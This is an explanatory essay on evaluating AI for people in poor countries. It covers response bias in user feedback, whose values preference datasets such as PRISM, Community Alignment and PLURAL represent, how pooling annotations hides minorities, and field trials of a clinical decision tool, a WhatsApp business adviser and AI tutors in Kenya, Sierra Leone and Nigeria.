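Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because most people will disappoint the interviewer only when the difference is large. In Bangalore, 38 of 50 students rejected the foreign interviewer's video when it was degraded, but other students favoured her video by 25 to 11 when the two videos were identical. Many pairs of chatbot answers differ only slightly, so teams should also include identical pairs, worded the same but perhaps read in a different order, and check whether people favour the one the interviewer seems to prefer.

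### Watching what people do

Usage records avoid some of the problems with asking for opinions. PAD, an organisation that gives farmers advice by phone, has tested whether a male or female narrator leads more farmers in Uganda, Ethiopia and India to answer its calls and keep listening. Farmers have little reason to stay on the line with a recording out of politeness. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), a test of an AI tool on four people, based its conclusions on measures such as message counts and time, which it judged less open to this kind of bias.

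As the M-Pesa team found, records still need interpretation. *ASHABot* (2024), a paper on a chatbot for Indian community health workers, reports that 96.8% of the responses from nurse-midwives were text. But the researchers saw them dictating messages through the phone's keyboard, because WhatsApp's own voice button, which users have to hold down, was less familiar. Developers who had only the figure might conclude that the nurse-midwives liked typing.

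People can also change what they do to please others, even when it costs them money. Shenoy and Lybbert (2023), in *Implementer Desirability Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied farmers in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Four local charities had spent two years encouraging some of them to grow pulses, such as lentils. The farmers tried the crops and mostly concluded that other crops paid better. Shenoy and Lybbert then invited farmers to order seed at a range of prices, drew one price at random and sold them the quantity they had requested at that price. The staff said they were evaluating the charity's work in half of the sessions and described a general study of pulses in the rest.

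In the general sessions, farmers from the programme bought less than half as much seed as other farmers. In sessions where the staff mentioned the evaluation, the two groups' purchases did not clearly differ. The reminder led farmers from the programme to spend about $1 more on seed, and it changed what farmers planted on about 2% of their land. Part of the gap closed because farmers outside the programme bought less after hearing about the evaluation. Even so, a charity that relied on purchases from the sessions with the reminder would have missed the programme's failure.

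These farmers had known the charities for years, and users may feel less loyalty to an anonymous app. Shenoy and Lybbert also cite experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, who changed what participants believed the researchers wanted and found only modest distortions. Shenoy and Lybbert expect less bias in questions about routine activities, such as market purchases, than in exercises set up for research, which is another reason to ask about events. The most reliable records probably come from ordinary use, after the project team has left and when users aren't thinking about an evaluation.

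### Voice messages

With an anonymous phone line, people who cannot read could comment without facing anyone. Farm Radio International's *Using automatic speech recognition to transcribe voice messages from African farmers* explains that the organisation's listeners leave recordings in many languages and dialects. Transcribing them takes so much work that the organisation has not been able to consider every contribution. In 2022 it began testing speech recognition with the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). Their system, Longa, covers Luganda, spoken in Uganda, and Bambara, spoken in Mali. IFPRI reports a 10% improvement over existing models on Luganda radio speech.

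Better transcription lets an organisation hear from more of its callers, but it does not make them more candid. Callers are also volunteers, and a message is not really anonymous if the system stores the phone number or a relative is listening. A chatbot team could test whether a voice line reduces response bias by randomly assigning users to either the line or a visiting interviewer. Both groups would compare the same two answers, one of them garbled and described as coming from the team's new chatbot. If fewer people on the voice line preferred the garbled answer, the team would have direct evidence that the line reduces the bias.

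## Surveys and preference datasets: whose values models are trained on

Careful interviewing can make people's choices more candid, but the choices still reflect only the preferences of the people interviewed. A model trained on the choices of graduates in Bangalore, for example, will learn what those graduates like. Charities usually rely on models trained with a company's preference data, so it matters whom the company recruited and which options it gave them.

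### Recruiting a wider range of people

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a much wider group than the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT. They found participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first completed a survey about their values and what they wanted from an AI model. They then held about six conversations with models, mostly on topics close to their values or controversial where they lived, and rated up to four competing answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The qualities people called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer.

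Participants needed good English and a laptop or desktop computer, which rules out most of the women who text a health line from a basic phone. Only 118 participants (7.9%) came from Africa, and only 43 had left school before finishing secondary education.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected a larger dataset, Community Alignment, for Meta. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. But the instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain some of their choices in English so that staff could check their work. Of the 1,192 Indian annotators, 69% were men and about 82% had completed higher education. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff helped them by video call.

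Annotators wrote some of the prompts, and an AI model wrote the rest. Zhang and colleagues told that model to avoid several sensitive topics, including physical health. This is a sensible precaution for a general dataset, but it probably leaves few comparisons that would help a pregnancy chatbot.

Recruiting different people also helps little if they choose between similar answers. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by surveying nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in all, from the same five countries. The prompts were everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and the answers varied on two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures: from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones, and from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression. People in every country differed widely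 in which answers they preferred. When 21 AI models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

This matters for training because annotators usually choose among answers that models have written. A set of four answers, drawn from a model in the usual way, included a traditional one only 15% of the time and one with survival values 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then had an AI judge label PRISM's answers as a consistently traditional person would, and trained a small model on the labels with DPO. The trained model beat the original at giving traditional answers in only 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When they instead asked a single model to write four answers with "diverse values" for each prompt, the figure rose to 81%. So a farmer in Odisha who wants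 advice that puts a safe harvest first may never be offered it, even if a company recruits her as an annotator.

### Models that speak the language

Another response is to build models for particular countries and languages. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for India with six global ones on the ten survey questions behind the two lines of values. With ordinary prompts, the average American's answers were closer to the average Indian's than any Indian model's were. With some other prompts, one Indian model, Sarvam-M, came closer than the average American, but Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built on, came closer still.

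The models also answered 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. For example, 53% of Indians and 17% of Americans thought military rule would be a good way to govern their country. Sarvam-M gave the answer "very bad" a probability of 98%. Three of the six Indian models leaned significantly towards American opinion, and none towards Indian opinion. Asking in Hindi moved two of them slightly towards Indian opinion.

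Extra training on Indian text did not reliably teach the models about Indian life either. Agarwal and colleagues could compare four of the Indian models with the global models they were built on. On questions about Indian customs, three scored lower than their global models, with one falling from 57% to 45%, and the fourth rose from 50% to 53%. The researchers blame a shortage of text written by people from the culture.

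This is good evidence that a model can learn a language without learning its speakers' opinions, but weaker evidence that such a model would serve them badly. A chatbot does not need to share the national view of military rule to advise a farmer on seed. The study also covers only one country, and its Indian models are small and old for late 2026. Language does make some difference. Zhang and colleagues found that some global models gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi than in English.

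### PLURAL: turning survey answers into comparisons

Some of the same researchers then tried to produce the missing preference data without recruiting annotators. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, for which trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people face to face in 92 countries. The survey's samples are nationally representative, so they should include many people who have never used a chatbot.

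The survey's questions fall into 59 groups. Agarwal and colleagues kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped the other 18, about facts or personal habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services, because such answers do not indicate what an AI should recommend. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

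For each respondent and each group of questions, an AI model received the person's demographic details and survey answers and wrote five realistic requests for advice that such a person might make. Each request came with a short preferred answer matching the survey response and a plausible opposing one. A further prompt expanded both answers into full chatbot replies. In one request written for a Zimbabwean respondent, a village mother whose husband works in Harare asks what to do if she is called up to defend the country.

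Three AI models, from OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, each wrote part of the text, all of it in English. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 comparisons in total, although multiplying 2,000 people by 41 groups and five requests gives 410,000.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1,500 online workers born in 75 countries | 3,603 online workers in five countries | 2,000 survey respondents in 20 countries |
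| What they did | Talked to AI models and rated the answers | Chose the best of four answers | Told an interviewer their values |
| Who wrote the requests | The participants | The annotators and an AI model | AI models |
| Who is missing | People without a computer or good English | People without English, and most people with little schooling | People in every African country except Zimbabwe |

Of the three datasets in the table, PLURAL draws on the most representative people, but none of them saw an AI model's answer. The other two record reactions to actual model answers, but from people who are much less like the poor.

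### How well PLURAL works

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested these versions against GLOBE, an older study that scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as how far people accept hierarchy. Each version answered 900 dilemmas, for instance whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 7. They measured error as the average distance between each version's scores and its country's GLOBE scores.

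Training on PLURAL reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the model where the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%. Training on 5,000 Indian comparisons based on survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, while the same number based on invented Indian characters reduced it by 7.0%.

The error for India fell from 1.30 points to 0.94, but that is still nearly twice the average distance between two of the five countries, which is 0.49. Some of the remaining error may come from comparing an AI judge's scores with questionnaire answers. The questionnaire's respondents were also middle managers, who are hardly typical of people in a poor country.

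The five versions also ended up very similar, an average of 0.09 points apart, so they kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries. The Indian version must have moved at least 0.36 points to reduce its error that much. Most of that movement was therefore probably in a direction shared by all five versions, away from the original model's habits, and relatively little was specific to India. Scoring the Indian version against Zimbabwe's profile would be a good way to check this. Agarwal and colleagues blame the training method for the lost variation, because another method kept 30% of the variation between countries with the same data.

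They also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. Evaluators chose the PLURAL version's answer over the original model's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. They chose it over the answer from a model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. These percentages come from the 36 dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so they overstate the difference users would notice in ordinary conversations. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

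Agarwal and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, which had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the test there. The test needed 30 or 40 people per country, whereas the values survey had interviewed at least 1,000 in each. Malaysia is much richer than Zimbabwe, so poverty alone doesn't explain the shortage. A crowdwork site reaches only people who have heard of it, signed up and found enough work to stay.

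No Zimbabwean evaluator judged the model meant to represent Zimbabwean values, and the evidence that it improved comes from an AI judge and a profile of managers. Survey data bring more people's values into a model without giving more people a chance to say that the model got them wrong. A proper test would probably need in-person interviewers who speak Shona and Ndebele, though their presence could bias the responses.

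### How pooled data hide a minority

Reaching a community is not enough if combining its answers then hides them. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Mistakes explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. Yet the main public datasets either have one annotator per example or reduce several opinions to one.

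Pooling annotators' preferences can hide a minority's objection. Suppose a national health line's chatbot can tell patients either to book a clinic visit through an app (answer X) or to come on a fixed day each week (answer Y). Of 1,000 annotators, 950 own smartphones and prefer X by 80 to 20. The other 50 have only basic phones and prefer Y by 90 to 10. X gets 760 votes from smartphone owners and 5 from basic-phone users, which is 76.5% of the pooled votes.

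Without the 50 people, the result would have been 80 to 20, so their strong objection changed it by only 3.5 percentage points. If all 50 had rejected X, it would have changed by another half a point. Examining the votes against X would not reveal the minority either, because smartphone owners cast 190 of those 235 votes. Hiring a million annotators in the same proportions would give the same result. The pooled data would favour Y only if the minority made up more than about 43% of the annotators.

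Training can then make the model give the majority's answer almost every time, even though people were divided. In the swollen feet example, the chatbot would in practice tell everyone to use the app.

Kirk and colleagues found something similar in real data when they simulated letting different groups of 100 Americans from PRISM choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the chosen model suited the population slightly better on average than when the 100 were a representative sample, but it suited non-white participants worse. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice among the four available.

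### Ways to serve both groups

In the health-line example, we assume that 1,000 patients divide the same way as the annotators, and we count patients as well served if they get the answer they prefer.

| Approach | Smartphone owners well served (of 950) | Basic-phone owners well served (of 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on pooled data | 760 | 5 | 765 |
| Separate models, every patient sent to the right one | 760 | 45 | 805 |
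| One model that guesses the patient's group and is right 90% of the time | 703 | 41 | 744 |
| One model that gives X and Y equally often | 475 | 25 | 500 |

Separate models perform best, but somebody has to define the groups and collect enough data from each. Training takes little computing power. Agarwal and colleagues trained each country's version on a single processor, but they used about 18,000 comparisons per country. Community Alignment's annotators typically made 67 each, so at that rate a dataset of the same size, built from real choices, would need about 270 basic-phone owners. The health line would also have to test and maintain two models, and repeat the work whenever a supplier retired the underlying model.

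Conditioning on the user means giving the model information about who is asking. It needs only one model, but when the minority is small, the people wrongly placed in it can outnumber those correctly placed. A guess that is right 90% of the time would place 95 smartphone owners in the minority by mistake and only 45 people correctly. The minority gains a great deal, but the total falls below that of the pooled model. Guessing may also require sensitive personal information, and a household that shares a phone has no single profile. The chatbot could instead ask patients whether they can use the app, which takes one extra message and is far more reliable than inferring the answer from their region or language.

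The last row of the table shows the result when the aim is instead to serve the worst-served group as well as possible. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's own choices, which would let developers measure "minority regret", the amount a group loses compared with having a model trained for it. Here the regret for basic-phone owners is 80 percentage points, because a model trained for them would suit 90% of them and the pooled model suits 10%. With only X and Y to choose from, a single model does best for the worst-served group by alternating between them, but this would suit only 50% of each group, which few health ministries would accept.

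A community-level rule could avoid the dilemma by changing the answers. Basic-phone owners might meet and agree that the chatbot must always mention a way to get an appointment without the internet. The chatbot would then give both the app and the clinic day, an answer that no annotator was offered. Smartphone owners would have to read one more sentence. Most of the effort would go into making and enforcing the rule, because somebody must organise and translate the meetings, keep a few confident speakers from deciding everything, and check that the model follows the rule. Rules can also conflict, and a rule that suits one village may annoy people in the next.

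The community also needs someone with control over the chatbot to adopt its rule. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they could ask participants for their views but could not give them power over the models that companies deploy. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), which they cite, is an early case of a company using public input to align a model. But it was a company's experiment with a general model, so it does not show that villagers could make and enforce rules for a clinic's chatbot.

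### Averages, stereotypes and needs

A national sample of 100 people can miss a whole community. PLURAL's samples match each country's mix of sex, age and education, but not its regions, incomes or languages. If a community makes up 1% of India's population, or more than 14 million people, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none of them. Agarwal and colleagues reply that country averages are only one possible target. They kept each respondent's values and background in the data, and the same method could use everyone in the survey. That would help with sampling, but developers would still have to decide which groups to train for.

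Country may also be the wrong unit for grouping people's values. In their survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues found large differences in values within countries but no clear differences between countries. They suggest this is because their prompts were everyday requests, whereas social surveys cover topics such as God and abortion, and they warn against assuming that such surveys apply directly to chatbots. PLURAL's evaluators did see national differences, but in dilemmas that Agarwal and colleagues had picked to reveal them, so both findings can be true. Questions to a farm or clinic chatbot are probably closer to everyday requests than to those dilemmas, in which case a national values profile would improve the answers less than PLURAL's tests suggest.

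The AI models that write the comparisons invent most of the details, so they could introduce stereotypes. In a South African study, *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked four chatbots to complete stories about people with different names. A character named Nompilo Tshuma woke up in a poor area, sustained by her family's sacrifices, while one with the Afrikaner name Schalk had a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join. The study was exploratory and covered only 96 stories, which the researchers interpreted themselves, so it can't establish how common the pattern is. But a model that stereotypes in this way could repeatedly turn a Zimbabwean's survey answers into stories of hardship.

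Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 of PLURAL's comparisons by hand and judged 98% faithful to the survey answers. They also found mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Only ten comparisons came from each country, too few to reveal a pattern in how the models portray Zimbabweans. DPO offers some protection, because the preferred and rejected answers respond to the same invented person, and training mainly rewards the difference between them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the line between representing a country and stereotyping it is unclear, and leave the question to later research.

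Data that accurately reflects people's values can also be harmful. If a respondent thought that bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to a job than women, PLURAL includes arguments for those views. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to impose their own values on the data. A developer who trained a chatbot on it would have to decide whether to impose theirs, since a woman asking for advice about work might otherwise get her country's average opinion of working women.

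Finally, knowing people's values is not enough to know their needs. In one of PLURAL's examples, a worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike at a factory that has had two accidents in a month. The preferred answer, based on a respondent's survey answers, is to stay out of the strike and report the danger to the personnel department or a government safety agency. The respondent may sincerely dislike such strikes, but the advice also assumes that the factory has a personnel department and that the agency will send an inspector, and a values survey contains no information about either.

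## Field trials of AI in clinics, businesses and schools

Field trials measure what happens to people after they act on an AI system's advice, whereas surveys and preference datasets record only what people value or choose. Researchers choose at random who gets the system, then compare patients' health, firms' profits or pupils' test scores. They have run such trials of a clinic tool and a business adviser in Kenya, and of AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Nigeria.

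### AI Consult and the quality of clinical notes

Clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, deliver most of Kenya's primary care. At Penda Health they may see five or six patients an hour. When AI Consult marks an officer's notes red, she has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but she can ignore the advice.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the AI Consult tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of its 15 Nairobi clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had it. They scored the patient history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.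 Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The results imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without AI and 48% with it. At about 400,000 visits a year, Penda could avoid treatment errors in 29,000 of them, but a great many visits would still involve such errors.

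The reviewers judged care only from the written notes, so if an officer asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer, they would mark the history as incomplete. AI Consult prompts officers to fill such gaps, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping rather than better care. History-taking errors fell most, by 32%, which fits this explanation. But reviewers also found fewer inappropriate medicines, which is harder to explain by record-keeping alone.

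OpenAI, which supplies the model, paid for the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis. Korom and colleagues also had AI models grade the visits. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% based on grading by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with 13% based on the doctors' grading. Developers who rely on AI judges, as PLURAL's did, might therefore overestimate how much a system helps.

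The tool achieved little at first. Penda ran it silently for officers without access, recording the alerts they would have seen. In the first month, officers who could see the alerts ended visits with a red alert unresolved only slightly less often than those who could not.

Because the alerts were changing so few decisions, Penda reviewed the advice, found it generally good and tried to persuade officers to use it. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and managers showed officers how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Engineers also cut the tool's response time to under three seconds and stopped it from recommending tests that Penda did not offer. The gap between the groups became large only after these changes.

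All the officers with AI Consult who answered an anonymous survey said it had improved the care they gave. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

### The randomized trial of patients' health

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial designed to measure patients' health. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda free computing credits but had no part in the analysis.

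Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases met this definition. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

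The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that it judged a treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI, and the results for diagnoses and the completeness of notes were similar. But the researchers found no clear improvement when they looked at particular conditions. Among feverish patients, for example, officers with AI handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases and officers without it in 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics still fell by about $0.15 per patient, perhaps because officers chose cheaper ones.

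Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, with a median score of 4. They did not know whether their officer had AI, and the typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Judging by patients' ratings alone, Penda would have had no reason to prefer either version of its service, even though doctors saw a difference in the notes.

Better decisions may have had little effect on health because many patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial was also too small to detect anything less than a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Penda had offered AI Consult to half its officers until four days before the trial began,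 so some of those who worked without it during the trial may already have learned from it.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The raw failure rate was slightly higher for officers with AI, but the trial's main statistical result, an adjusted odds ratio, shows lower odds of failure with AI. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. The raw numbers give a ratio of about 1.08. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues got 0.77, which means 23% lower odds with AI.

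The reversal probably happened because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group that sees more patients there will look worse.

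| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both together | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

Officers with AI had better results than officers without it in each clinic but worse results overall, because most of their patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. The adjustment compares officers with and without AI in the same clinic and accounts for differences between individual officers.

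The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it does not prove that AI Consult helped. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher odds of failure, or from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

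### What officers did with red alerts

The panel of doctors also reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert. They rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 1.1% as clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

A small percentage can still mean frequent errors. By the end of the 2025 study, about 35% of visits triggered a red alert at some stage. A clinic with 60 patients a day would therefore have about 21 visits with red alerts, and almost one of those would include unsafe or inappropriate advice. The officer is supposed to catch that advice, but she was given the tool because she also makes mistakes.

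The doctors judged the officers much more harshly than the AI. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. They had rated only 82 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice they considered safe and appropriate. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions they had followed it at least in part. The doctors probably thought that officers should have followed more of the advice.

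The officers may sometimes have had good reasons that were not in the notes, such as a patient who could not pay for another test. Even so, a more accurate model would fix only a small part of the problem. In the 2025 study, coaching made officers more likely to resolve red alerts. The trial added no incentives to use the tool because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to test it under ordinary conditions.

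Of the trial's patients, 27 went to hospital and 6 died, but reviewers concluded that AI Consult had caused none of these events. The trial could still have missed a rare harm. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing no such case among the 4,693 patients in the AI group would be (1 - 1/10,000)^4,693, or about 63%. At Penda's volume of visits, that rate would mean about 40 people harmed a year. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a difference as proof that care with AI is equally safe.

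### Business advice by WhatsApp

Clinical officers can use their medical training to judge an AI's advice, but the small-business owners in a Kenyan trial had to judge it by themselves. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 entrepreneurs in 2023 for *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026) and randomly gave 322 of them a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to business guides, which they apparently did not use. The owners sold food, clothes and farm produce, among other things, and their average profit was about 19,600 Kenyan shillings (roughly $150) a month.

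On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue and profit, but results differed by how well firms had been doing beforehand. Firms in the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it. Those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better, though this gain is less certain than the loss and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The difference between the two halves remained significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

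The owners reported these sales and profits themselves, and politeness might have led them to inflate the figures. But it is hard to see why politeness would lead weaker owners to report losses. Experience with AI does not explain the pattern either, because the researchers found no clear difference between owners who used ChatGPT every week and those who did not.

Otis and colleagues found that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and concluded that the difference came from which advice they followed. The adviser gave several numbered suggestions at a time, some useful and some harmful. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that weaker owners were more likely to follow generic tips such as cutting prices or advertising more. These can raise costs or reduce revenue without solving the firm's actual problem. Stronger owners tended to choose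 suggestions that suited their circumstances.

Two of the conversations illustrate this. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser suggested bulk discounts and buy-one-get-one-free offers, which would have reduced the seller's margin further. It also suggested other dairy products. The seller tried some, but could not find a reliable supplier and reported that customers did not like them. The adviser then proposed cheese and ice cream. The owner of a fast-food stall, from the stronger half, asked how to beat the competition beside a minibus station. When the adviser proposed unusual dishes, the owner objected to the cost and asked what would happen if customers disliked them. The adviser then recommended using cheap local ingredients and testing one change at a time.

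The researchers anticipated part of the problem, so they told the model to avoid costly solutions and warned owners that its advice could be wrong. But a warning does not help an owner tell which of five plausible suggestions will lose money. Preference training might not help either, since a labeler comparing two lists of business tips does not see the shop's accounts. An adviser that asked about costs and margins before suggesting a discount might do less harm, but this trial did not test one.

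### AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

The trials in schools had better average results. For Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers led by Google DeepMind studied 1,763 pupils in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District. They randomly chose half the maths classes in each school and grade to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced a topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The software was set to ask guiding questions and gave direct solutions in only about 2% of its messages.

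An outside firm wrote and scored the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a mid-ranked pupil past about 10 in 100 classmates. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation increase in a pupil's starting score, so the estimated gain was about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below average and about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that new educational technology often widens such gaps and say they want theirs to narrow them.

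The results also differed by grade. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 standard deviations with Gemini, while grade 7 pupils scored 0.08 lower with it than without it. There were only 16 grade 7 classes, so the small loss may not be real. Both grades took the same test, and the older pupils probably started with higher scores, so some of the apparent advantage of being good at maths may come from being in grade 8.

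Google and Fab AI suspect that poor reading holds weaker pupils back, but pupils who read English better did not benefit more. Working in pairs may have helped the poor readers, or the reading test may have been too hard to show differences in reading ability.

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025) tested an after-school English programme for the World Bank in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 at nine public schools worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which used GPT-4 at the time, in twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Teachers supplied an opening prompt for each topic and walked round to keep pupils on task.

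The main result is a gain of 0.31 standard deviations, but that test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which pupils could have learned simply by taking part in the programme. The gain in English alone was about 0.24. On the school's ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year, the gain was 0.21. This last figure is the most convincing because the researchers did not write the exam.

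De Simone and colleagues equate the English gain with 1.5 years of normal schooling. This implies that an ordinary school year in Nigeria adds only about 0.16 standard deviations, so even a moderate gain looks large when expressed in years of schooling.

Two weaknesses make the Nigerian result less certain than the one from Sierra Leone. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the gain includes the effect of up to 18 more hours of English with a teacher present. De Simone and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because tutoring in large groups usually has little effect, but they recommend testing the programme against lessons without AI. Many pupils also missed the final test. Of those chosen by lottery for the programme, 64% took the test, compared with 50% of the others. If the weakest pupils in the programme stayed away, the gain would look too large. The gain remained positive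 when the researchers recalculated it under cautious assumptions about the missing pupils.

Pupils at every level gained something, but those with better earlier marks gained more, as in Sierra Leone, and so did those from better-off homes. Teachers and staff reported that for many of the poorer pupils, this was one of the first times they had used a computer.

Both tests took place as soon as the programmes ended, so nobody knows how much the pupils remembered a year later. De Simone and colleagues project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year, assuming that every session adds as much as the one before. That assumption is optimistic, because excitement like that of the children in Sierra Leone, whose teachers described them rushing to class to use Gemini, may fade. Relying on a chatbot for answers could also do harm over time. De Simone and colleagues cite a study in Turkey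 which found that language models can impair learning when pupils depend on them too heavily, and that prompts designed to protect learning gave better results. The evidence on laptops in Peru was more informative because researchers followed those pupils for ten years.

### Do the trials support amplification?

Toyama's amplification thesis predicts that people who start ahead will gain most from a technology, and stronger users did gain more in all three trials that compared them with weaker users. In the tutoring trials, average scores rose, but the gap between strong and weak pupils probably widened, as the thesis predicts.

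The results from the Kenyan businesses fit less well with the thesis that technology only magnifies the capacity people have. By that thesis, weak businesses should have gained a little from the AI adviser, but they lost 10%. Saying that the adviser magnified poor judgment would stretch the thesis to fit any result. A more specific explanation is that the AI gave owners a lot of advice of mixed quality, which helped those who could tell good advice from bad and hurt the rest. If this is right, a charity can't assume an adviser that helps its best users is harmless to the others.

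Heeks's design-reality gap is another possible explanation for the unequal gains in the schools. In both countries, teachers aimed the lessons at the official curriculum for the grade, but many pupils were probably years behind it. A tutor that started from what each pupil already knew might help the weakest most. If it did, the unequal gains would have come from the lessons' design rather than the pupils' limited capacity.

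AI Consult provides some evidence on each side. Officers' notes and treatment plans improved without any extra doctors, so the tool supplied some missing expertise. But it made little difference until Penda coached its staff, and Penda was unusually well prepared to do so. It had used electronic records since 2017, and earlier automatic reminders and other efforts to improve care had raised its compliance with treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Neither study reports whether weaker or stronger officers gained more.

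The people in these trials were also not the poorest. Nine in ten of the Kenyan entrepreneurs had at least started college, and the Nigerian researchers chose schools that already had computer labs. Insured patients made more than half of the visits in Penda's 2025 study. The schools in Sierra Leone were probably the most typical of a low-income setting, but the project stationed a monitor in each one to charge the devices and call for help when something broke.

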